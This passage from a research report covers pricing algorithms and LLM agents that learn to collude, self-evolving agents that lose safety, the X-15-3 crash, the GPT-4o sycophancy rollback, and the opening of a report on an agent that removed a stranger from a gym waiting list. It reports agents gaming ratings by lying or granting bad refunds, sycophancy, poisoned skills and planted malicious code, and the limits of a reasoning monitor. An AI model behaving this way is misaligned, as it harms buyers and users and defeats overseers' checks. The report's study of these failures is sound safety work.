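Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same pattern after a price cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, prices eventually returned to the same levels or cycle from all 225 possible starting combinations. Because prices in those pairs return after any disturbance, their return after a price cut is poor evidence of a response to cheating.

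Calvano and colleagues argued against a purely mechanical explanation. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut further before prices recovered, which would be odd if the system were simply drifting back to its resting state. This shows that prices fall further before they recover, but it doesn't show that the programs avoid cutting prices because low prices would follow.

A more direct test is whether a program can earn more by departing from the strategy it has learned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single-period price cut loses money in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the best long-term plan against each rival, with the rival's strategy held fixed, and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%. Prices in these pairs stay high because the programs stop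 experimenting before they find the better plan.

The dispute predates the 2026 audit. Lambin argues that high prices come from programs learning at the same time and that the apparent punishments are spurious. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and say that how the programs explore explains the difference between spurious and genuine cases. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, argue that random exploration produces the genuine kind. For the original Q-learning market, the 2026 audit is stronger evidence because it checks the best plan, not just a single price cut. It does not settle the dispute for other learners, and *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports high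 prices that do fit a pattern of reward and punishment.

The explanation matters for testing, even though buyers pay the same high price either way. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can sustain high prices without punishment, so a regulator who looks only for punishment can miss them. Testing one program at a time can also fail. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use a price index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Their programs averaged 0.67 with the partners they had trained with, but only 0.16 against nine scripted opponents and 0.13 with partners they had not trained with. An engineer who tested one of these programs against standard opponents would see nearly competitive prices and might well approve it.

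Splitting up the pairs lowers the profit gain only temporarily if the programs keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues matched their programs with new partners, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Training time and fragile settings

Q-learning is very slow. At a mid-range setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change hourly. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, that firms can do some of the training offline, and that other algorithms learn faster.

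*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested such an algorithm in the same market. The algorithm uses neural networks, so it also learns about similar prices from a result at one price. It reached high prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly changes, with an average profit gain of about 30%. The evidence for punishment is weaker. Once prices were high, a one-period price cut lost money in 36% of tests, but the share had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. The 36% alone therefore doesn't show that the programs had learned to punish. Profitable cuts gained 1% at most.

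Critics also object that the result depends on an unusual algorithm and market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which enough random experimentation removes the collusion. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other standard algorithms in a market where all buyers go to the cheaper seller. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB, which favours options it has tried too little to rule out. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the ceiling.

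Calvano and colleagues had varied their own market and still found high profits. The profit gain was 80% with moderately unpredictable demand, 70% with a finer grid of 100 prices, and a little under 60% when a firm entered and left at random. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a finer grid had a much larger effect, lowering their price index from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. The two results are hard to compare, since one measures profits and the other prices, and the later study stopped training after a fixed two million steps. But they show that a technical choice with no obvious connection to competition can change how much buyers pay.

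### Language models as price setters

A language model needs no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents built on GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 periods, which would take less than two weeks if prices changed hourly. Each agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits from the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The model's weights never changed, so any learning took place in this stored text.

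The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit but no instructions to collude. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions of the prompt. The version that repeated the importance of profit brought profits close to the monopoly level. The version that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales volume gave an average price of about 1.69. Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79. Telling the agents that earlier profit is better than later profit made almost no difference, although theory predicts that impatient firms will compete harder.

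The researchers also tested whether the stored plans affect prices. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered them by 0.038. Both versions also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

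High prices are less stable when sellers differ or there are more of them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and set their patience by telling them how far ahead to maximise profits.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
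| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Mixing models of different sizes did not help buyers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm connects the model to its market also affects prices. Agents that set one price per period from the full history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received a summary and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. A team that checks only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

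### From simulated markets to real ones

None of these percentages estimates how often the problem occurs in practice. A profit gain of 85% describes one simulated market, and repeating the simulation 1,000 times makes that figure more precise but doesn't show how many real markets resemble the simulated one. Keppo and colleagues say that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

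Frick cites some field evidence on older pricing software, from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted them alone. This fits the simulations, where high prices come from programs interacting. It does not establish that the stations' software learned to keep prices high by itself, since firms rarely disclose how their pricing programs work.

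## Experiments on language-model agents that change themselves

The price-setting agents in the previous section could change only their own notes. Self-evolving agents can change much more, and several research groups have measured how safely these agents behave before and after such changes.

The update rule from the first section, θ' = f(θ, τ, r), can change an agent's model, its memory, its tools (the programs it can call) and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows, such as writing three answers and then choosing one). According to Shao and colleagues, designers look for an f that maximises the agent's total usefulness over many tasks, and usefulness normally means performance. That total therefore need not fall when the agent becomes more willing to write malware.

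Most of the experiments measure this willingness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that an agent carries out. A higher rate means that the agent has become less cautious, an emergent change that nobody chose. It doesn't mean that the agent does harm unprompted. Fewer tests look for harm in response to ordinary requests, as with the refund agent.

### Memories of harmless work

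SE-Agent is a coding agent that summarises its past attempts into strategies and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 software problems, using Qwen3-Coder-480B. They then added the stored strategies to the model's input and gave the model the 160 malware requests from the RedCode-Gen test.

The model refused 99.4% of the requests (all but one) without the memory and 54.4% with it. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or from one request to 33. In the remaining 40 cases with the memory, the model neither refused nor produced code that counted as a success. The share of software problems it solved also rose, from 46% to 60%, so a team that looked only at performance would have approved the update.

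The content of the strategies may not have been the cause. The input with memory was much longer, and it also included an instruction to use lessons from earlier successes to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues did not test that instruction or the extra length separately.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a control for length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents first collected memories only from harmless work, such as 812 tasks on realistic copies of shops, forums and other websites. The researchers then tested the agents on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks. The attack success rate rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

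Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests, and the failure rate rose in all 21 combinations. Chance could explain six extra failures in 100, but it is a poor explanation for such a consistent rise. This is true even though the combinations are not independent, since the models faced the same requests.

For the control, the researchers used agents that keep adding memories as they work. They removed the memories and lengthened the general instructions until the input was as long as before. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART:

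| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The rates stay close to the starting level when the instructions are merely longer, which suggests that the change comes from what the memories contain. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, the added text repeats that the agent should make a plan and try the task, so general encouragement does not seem to be enough to change the rates either.

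Each memory looks harmless on its own. In a simulated home, one agent had stored the advice that a task can succeed if one follows a sequence of steps. When told to open a cabinet and break a window, it cited this advice and planned to find the cabinet, open it, find the window and break it. Zhao and colleagues think that such memories show an agent how to proceed but never when to stop. Consistent with this, agents that retrieved more memories at a time behaved less safely.

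Part of the rise occurred because the agent had become more competent, not less cautious. Annotators reviewed cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so that it completed a task it would previously have failed. These made up at most 17% of the cases on BrowserART, but between 18% and 39% in the simulated home. The practical risk is still higher, but a test that counts only completed harm doesn't distinguish between these causes.

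### The refund agent's sudden change

For the refund agent, Shao and colleagues used two kinds of test. In the first, they wrote the memories by hand. Each of 40 cases, from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, came with three past successes and three past failures that made a harmful shortcut look like the best way to get a high rating. None of the seven models took the shortcut without these memories. In a single run with them, the models took it in about 68% of cases overall, from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

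In a medical case, a user reports a gunshot wound, and the records show that reassurance gets better ratings than sending people to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured the user and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call the emergency services and explained that the ratings did not apply to a real emergency. Most models did better in finance than in customer service, perhaps because requests involving crime or danger to life trigger their safety training more strongly than a needless refund does.

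Because the researchers wrote these memories, the test shows what models do with a skewed record, but not whether an agent would build up such a record by itself. The second test comes closer to answering that question. A simulated customer made requests and rated the answers over 100 rounds, and the agent stored each rating. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten fixed queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

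A single stored case can apparently change an agent's behaviour suddenly. A release gate that tested this agent only every 50 rounds would have passed it at round 50 and not tested it again until round 100. The exact timing is less certain, because even a perfect score on ten queries is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The new behaviour may therefore have started to form earlier.

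The results also depend on how the simulated customers are instructed. Shao and colleagues publish the instructions for one customer, a drone shopper who must give a high score only if the salesperson lies about what the drone can do. An agent that learns to lie to this customer has learned what the scenario was designed to reward. Results from this scenario can show that agents follow bad incentives, but not how often ordinary customer ratings create them.

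### A workflow that picks the fullest answer

AFlow is a program that rearranges an agent's workflow and keeps the versions that score best. Shao and colleagues let it improve a coding agent for 20 iterations. In the initial workflow, the model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote one answer in a single step. In the final workflow, it wrote three answers independently and chose among them. The agent's accuracy on ordinary programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

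On the malware requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Nothing in the new workflow mentions safety or looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues traced the change in results to the choosing step, which tended to pick the more detailed answer. In one case it picked a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate the contact.

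Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model refuses 36.3% of the time, its three attempts are independent, and the choosing step always prefers code to a refusal. The agent then refuses only when all three attempts are refusals:

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

This is close to the observed 5.6%. The match is partly luck, since three attempts at the same request tend to agree. But it shows that a workflow can remove most refusals without making the model itself more willing to write malware. Testing the model alone would therefore reveal no change.

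Shao and colleagues also gave this model a memory and tested it on the same requests. Refusals fell from 46.3% to 11.9% and attack success rose from 53.1% to 75.0%. They conclude that the workflow did more damage, which is true for attack success, but memory reduced refusals by slightly more percentage points. Before any change, the same model refused 46.3% of the requests in the memory set-up and 36.3% in the workflow set-up, so a ten-point difference between set-ups can arise without self-evolution.

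### Tools the agent writes, and tools it finds

An agent can write a small program for one task and save it for later ones. To test whether this is safe, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair is harmless, such as extracting files from an archive into a folder. The second is similar but needs more care. In this example, the archive may contain a file path crafted to overwrite something elsewhere on the computer. On average across eight models, 65.5% of runs were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 56%, and GPT-4o the highest, 76%.

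In slightly more than half of the unsafe runs, the saved tool had a flaw. In the others, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in the ages and postal codes, which somebody could use to identify the patients. Scanning the tool for flaws would not have revealed this problem, because the tool did what it was written to do.

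However, the 65.5% has no baseline, because the researchers did not give the second task to agents without saved tools. Those agents might have written equally unsafe code from scratch. The figure shows that agents often write and reuse unsafe tools, but not that reuse makes the agents less safe.

Another test in the same study gave worse results, but it measured exposure to attack rather than emergent harm. The researchers planted malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. The agents refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the time. Their instructions told them to rely mainly on the project's description and to treat the code as a reference, so it is unsurprising that they missed the malicious code. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction, listing poisoned memories as attacks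 and drift caused by an agent's own experience as a separate safety problem.

The same distinction applies to saved procedures, which developers call skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent for a script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and tells the agent to save the script as the standard set-up. Much later, in a new session, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent installs the script that leaks the files.

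Mao and colleagues tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. They combined the programs with several methods of saving skills, for 21 combinations. Each agent worked through malicious and harmless tasks in turn. The researchers then wiped everything except the saved skills and gave each agent three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 went on to do harm.

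When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Most of the harm therefore came from the attacker's requests, and little of it emerged from ordinary work. In a second test, however, 16% of the new tasks in two of the combinations ended in harm with no malicious tasks beforehand. Mao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

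### Training on its own exercises

In the experiments so far, the weights stay fixed. Absolute Zero is a training method in which a model invents programming exercises, solves them, and updates its weights according to whether the solutions run correctly. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. The share of safe answers fell for every model on all three general safety tests, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. In the two models specialised for code, the share of malware requests refused fell much further, from 31.3% to 0.6% in the smaller model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the larger.

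When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually, whereas the refund agent's had collapsed suddenly. Because of this kind of slow drift, a release gate needs to compare new versions against a fixed one.

The exercises contained nothing harmful. To find the cause, Shao and colleagues trained the same starting model on the correct solutions as ordinary examples. On one test, the starting model gave safe answers 70.5% of the time. This fell to 63.5% after Absolute Zero and to 52.25% after the ordinary training. The damage can therefore occur even when the model does not choose its own exercises, and an engineer who retrains a model by hand on harmless, correct solutions may have the same problem. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training, which developers usually add late, leaves only a shallow habit that later training for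 performance can overwrite.

A later experiment, in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), supports the general pattern with models that started out much more cautious. Models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first, but about 70–75% after 500 steps of self-training by either of two methods. Most of the decline came in the first 200 steps.

Agents that operate a computer can also lose caution in this way. SEAgent learns to use desktop programs by practising on exercises that get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues gave it 140 risky tasks, and the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% before this practice to 55.3% after it. Some of the increase came from greater skill, since the agent had also become better at ordinary tasks. But it also intended the unsafe action more often in most categories, and it no longer avoided phishing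 websites as it had before.

These results differ from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. The best-known case, which Shao and colleagues cite, is a model that learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers on other subjects. Researchers chose those bad examples deliberately, whereas nobody supplies bad examples in self-training, and its main effect so far is weaker refusal rather than a broad change in what the model tries to do. Emergent misalignment also varies a lot between test questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. If something similar held for self-training, it could help engineers choose what to test after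 an update, but none of these studies has tried it.

### Newer models and ordinary requests

Most of the models above date from 2024 and 2025. The closest to a replication on newer models is *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. None of the experiments described here included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

*SEABench* is also closer to the refund agent than to a malware test, because no user asks for anything harmful. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. It first does several tasks that reward thoroughness or speed, and it may change its standing instructions, memory or tools in response. The researchers then freeze it and give it further ordinary tasks, each of which it could complete safely. In one failure, an agent rewrote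 a tool that had hidden sensitive details by default, so that the tool hid them only on request. In other cases, a rule meant for one task became a rule for all future tasks.

Das and colleagues report that the changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 44%, while copies that were not allowed to change failed none. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers rewrote tasks repeatedly until the changed agent failed and the unchanged one did not. Such a search would find cases even if the changes had no effect. If two identical agents each failed a quarter of their tests at random, the first would fail and the second pass in about 19% of them.

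A fairer comparison uses every version of the tasks that the search tried. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435, or 32%, and the unchanged agents failed 833, or 24%. Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one in 242, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The search kept steering the tasks towards failures of the changed agent, so these rates don't estimate how often the agents would fail in everyday use. The experiment does show that newer models can pick up harmful habits from ordinary work with no attacker involved. The changed agents also completed more of the tasks, 47% against 36%, which is why someone would want to deploy them.

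### Small tests and model judges

Several of these results rest on very few cases. Shao and colleagues also tested whether memories make an agent more likely to invent a result when a tool is broken. The rate rose by ten percentage points in both models, from 60.0% to 70.0% in GPT-4.1, but with 30 tasks that is three extra cases per model. The fall in malware refusals from 159 to 87, however, is far too large to be explained by the choice of test requests. It still comes from one agent with one set of stored strategies, and another set might do more or less damage.

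Language models did nearly all of the grading, and their agreement with people was good where researchers checked it. In the 40 cases with hand-written memories, Shao and colleagues' human judges disagreed with the model on at most two cases per agent. For the unsafe tools, agreement was 0.72 for one agent and 0.82 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mao and colleagues had people label 450 runs, and their second model judge agreed with the majority roughly 94% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

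Random grading errors also tend to make a before-and-after difference look smaller, because they add noise to both measurements. Errors that depend on the change itself are more worrying. For example, agents with memories often write longer and better organised answers, and if the judge wrongly scores polished answers as successful, measured harm would rise even though actual harm had not. Das and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 both as a tested model and as the judge of all the models, which is another possible source of bias.

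### Remedies that work only in part

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for three of the four kinds of change. They told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. They gave the self-trained model a short round of safety training on 1,000 examples. They also added an instruction to the workflow's choosing step to avoid unsafe answers.

| Remedy | What the test measured | Before self-change | After self-change | With the remedy |
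|---|---|---|---|---|
| "References" instruction | Refusals of malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| "References" instruction | Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| "References" instruction | Harmful shortcuts with hand-written memories | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Safety retraining | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Safety instruction in the workflow | Refusals of malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
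| Safety instruction in the workflow | Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

All of these remedies helped, but none restored the starting level. The instruction about memories recovered little more than a quarter of the lost refusals, though it did not reduce performance on the 50 software problems. Safety retraining looks best, since it recovered nearly three quarters of the loss, but that loss was only 18 answers out of 400, of which the retraining recovered 13. An agent that continues to train itself could lose them again. The workflow instruction requires somebody to discover first which step is causing the trouble.

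In the test with planted code, telling the agents to check each project for safety raised the refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0% in Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the original failure therefore came from agents not checking the projects. But every project in the test was malicious, so it could not measure how many harmless projects the agents would have refused under the same instruction.

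In other tests, Zhao and colleagues let agents store memories of harmful requests alongside memories of harmless ones. When the memories of harmful requests recorded refusals, the attack success rate rose much less than before, even if records of carrying out harmful requests were mixed in. But the agents also became too cautious, completing fewer harmless tasks because they had begun to refuse those too.

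Correcting an agent's memory may work better than warning the agent about it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave nine models contaminated memories and found that safety instructions offered limited protection, while correcting the memories was more effective. Mao and colleagues applied a similar approach to skills in a system called SafeEvolve. Before the agent saves a new skill, a second model marks unsafe passages and another component deletes or narrows them. Skills that later lead to harm are removed from the library.

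On the agent program OpenClaw, SafeEvolve cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks there from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version, which tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, had 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. Mao and colleagues give the least emphasis to the comparison with SecureClaw, an existing rule-based security check, which had 4.7% harm and 60.0% completion. The test had 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differed in harm by only one task, and the simpler check looks like the better choice on these figures.

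Das and colleagues instead tried to catch harm just before it happens. Their monitor checks the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 produces before it acts, looking for risks that appear there but are left unresolved. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. In that test 41% of the outputs were harmful; if only 1% were, the same monitor would raise roughly 14 false alarms for each harmful output it caught. It did worst when the fault was in a tool, catching 55% of harmful outputs, compared with about 90% when the fault was in memory or standing instructions. This is because the reasoning can look harmless while the tool does the damage. The monitor also cannot work on models whose developers hide their reasoning, such as Grok 4.3.

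Shao and colleagues recommend that developers log every change an agent makes to itself and keep a tested way to undo it. Undoing changes to memory, tools or workflow should restore the old behaviour completely, because the model's weights have not changed. But the agent also loses what it learned. Deleting SE-Agent's strategies would bring back its refusals, but it would also lower its success rate on software problems from 60% to 46%.

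## Accidents and incidents in real systems

Researchers who find a harmful change in a laboratory agent can delete its memories and rerun the test, but investigators of an accident in a real system usually have to work out the cause from whatever records survive. One of the most closely studied cases is the 1967 crash of a plane whose control system was adaptive but did not learn.

### The X-15-3 crash

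The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. Only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system, the Honeywell MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, then broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams.

The controller had to work in air that ranged from almost nothing to quite dense. In thin air the tail surfaces have little effect and have to move a long way, but the same movement lower down would be far too strong. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller dealt with this:

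1. It converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation.
2. It subtracted the aircraft's actual rate of rotation.
3. It multiplied the difference by a number called the gain and moved the tail surfaces by the result.
4. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a preset size.

For example, if the aircraft rotates at 3 degrees per second when it should rotate at 5, a gain of 0.5 moves the surfaces by 1 degree. A higher gain makes the aircraft follow commands more closely, until the corrections start to overshoot. The small, steady oscillation, which engineers call a limit cycle, shows that the gain is near its safe limit. If the tail becomes ten times as effective during a descent, the oscillation grows, and the controller, which does not measure the air, should cut the gain to roughly a tenth.

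Only the gain adapted, and it changed by a rule that engineers had written. The controller kept nothing from one flight to the next. It was also built from analogue electronics, so the crash is a precedent for accidents involving adaptive software rather than an example of one.

The rule inferred the right gain from the oscillation, which could make it set the gain too low or too high. Electrical noise could lower the gain too far. On one flight this made the controller perform so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. Large commands could overload the electronics and mask the small oscillation, so that the controller raised the gain past the safe limit. The controls then oscillated more and more until they were moving as fast as they could, and from then on the oscillation sustained itself. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces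 for pitch and roll, so an overload in pitch also took away control of roll.

NASA had tested the system thoroughly by the standards of the time. Engineers found several problems only when they connected the electronics to a full-size simulator of the X-15's controls, after computer studies and flights in an F-101 had failed to reveal them. After repairs, the system met all its specifications in seven acceptance flights. By November 1967 it had completed 64 flights without a loss, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence only that the loss rate was below about 4.7% per flight. On two earlier flights, the overload had briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

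### How an electrical fault became a crash

The trouble on the last flight began with an experiment. Engineers had mounted a probe on the right wing to measure shock waves, using an off-the-shelf motor to move it. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without incident, so they accepted it for all flight conditions. NASA explains in a later article that the motor contained a high-voltage part, which arced in the thin air higher up. The disturbance spread into the guidance, navigation and control electronics.

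Adams's failing instruments also gave him conflicting information. One pointer on the main attitude display normally showed sideslip, the sideways angle between the aircraft's nose and its path, but the pilot could switch it to show something else. Engineers had modified this display for a scientific experiment, and it did not indicate which mode it was in. A pilot who mistakes the mode can turn farther off course while trying to correct the error. NASA considers the missing indication a primary contributing factor. Ground controllers did not tell Adams about the faults they noticed, because they assumed he knew more than they did.

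According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo and putting a heading indicator in the control room.

The aircraft entered a spin and recovered. The controls then began the self-sustaining oscillation, and the aircraft kept pitching, rolling and yawing until the forces broke it apart.

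### How much of this was the controller's fault?

Popular accounts tend to blame the controller. For example, The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) attributes the aircraft's oscillation as it fell into thicker air to the adaptive system.

Some researchers have also focused on the controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the circumstances by combining the aircraft's full motion with a detailed model of the MH-96. Their *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) examines how the controller and the aircraft together might have become unstable. They also propose a modern adaptive controller, designed using a mathematical stability argument, that allows for the limited travel of the control surfaces.

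In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) reconstructed the flight data, simulated the controller, and analysed the electrical, control and instrument failures together. They reached new conclusions about why the controller behaved as it did, and they consider its behaviour alongside interactions between systems and flaws in the cockpit design. Orr told NASA that the oscillation was one of several faults that people had considered harmless within their own subsystems. His team explained the oscillation with describing-function analysis, an old pencil-and-paper technique for predicting when a control system will oscillate. He thinks designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

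These accounts can be reconciled because they mostly explain different parts of the accident. The simulation by Dydek and colleagues mostly addresses whether the controller and aircraft could become unstable together. The electrical fault and the displays better explain why the aircraft was flying at the wrong angle in the first place. The controller probably did not start the accident, but its oscillation prevented the recovery. A better controller might have saved the aircraft after the spin, although a simulation cannot establish what a disoriented pilot would have done with it. In its 1971 report, NASA also put some of the blame on the installation, because the existing mechanical linkage let the pilot give larger commands than the new electronics could handle.

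The crash meets the three-part test for harmful emergent behaviour because nobody specified the runaway oscillation, it required several parts acting together, and a man died. The oscillation arose through interaction, not learning. Engineers had recognised during development that large commands could overload the controls, but the crash still qualifies because the test depends on what people chose rather than what they foresaw.

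### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The second of OpenAI's two post-mortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), is the more detailed.

This was a periodic update rather than online learning, so OpenAI had a natural point for a release gate and had several checks there.

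OpenAI trains new versions partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

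Changes that are harmless one at a time can do this in combination, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0, while user ratings give the honest answer 0 and the flattering one 1.5. If ratings have a weight of 25% and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.375. If a second new signal scores the answers as the ratings do and also has a weight of 25%, the main signal's weight falls to 50% and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.5. An engineer who tested either new signal without the other would see no problem.

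The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did those of its A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before, but none of its release tests measured it. It released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

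The A/B tests were a weak check for this fault because they measured users' approval, and the update had trained the model partly on that same approval. A model that flattered people would do well in both training and testing, just as the refund agent would pass a test based on customer ratings. The testers' unease was vaguer evidence, but it did not depend on users' approval.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try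 new versions earlier.

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the change, but the evidence about which part of the update caused it is weaker. OpenAI could have trained versions that each left out one change, much as Calvano and colleagues removed suspected causes from their simulated market. The post-mortem reports no such results, and its wording ("we believe") is suitably cautious.

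Nobody at OpenAI chose sycophancy, and it came from learning and a combination of changes, but the harm required by the three-part test is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance, and bad advice can clearly harm a distressed user, but the post-mortems do not link any injury to the update. The case meets the test if encouraging anger or impulsive decisions counts as harm in itself, which seems reasonable.

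### The agent that cancelled a stranger's place

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. According to Press.lv's *«Он хотел помочь». ИИ-агент взломал сайт фитнес-клуба*, this happened in April. The user, Andrew, who works in the AI industry, was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

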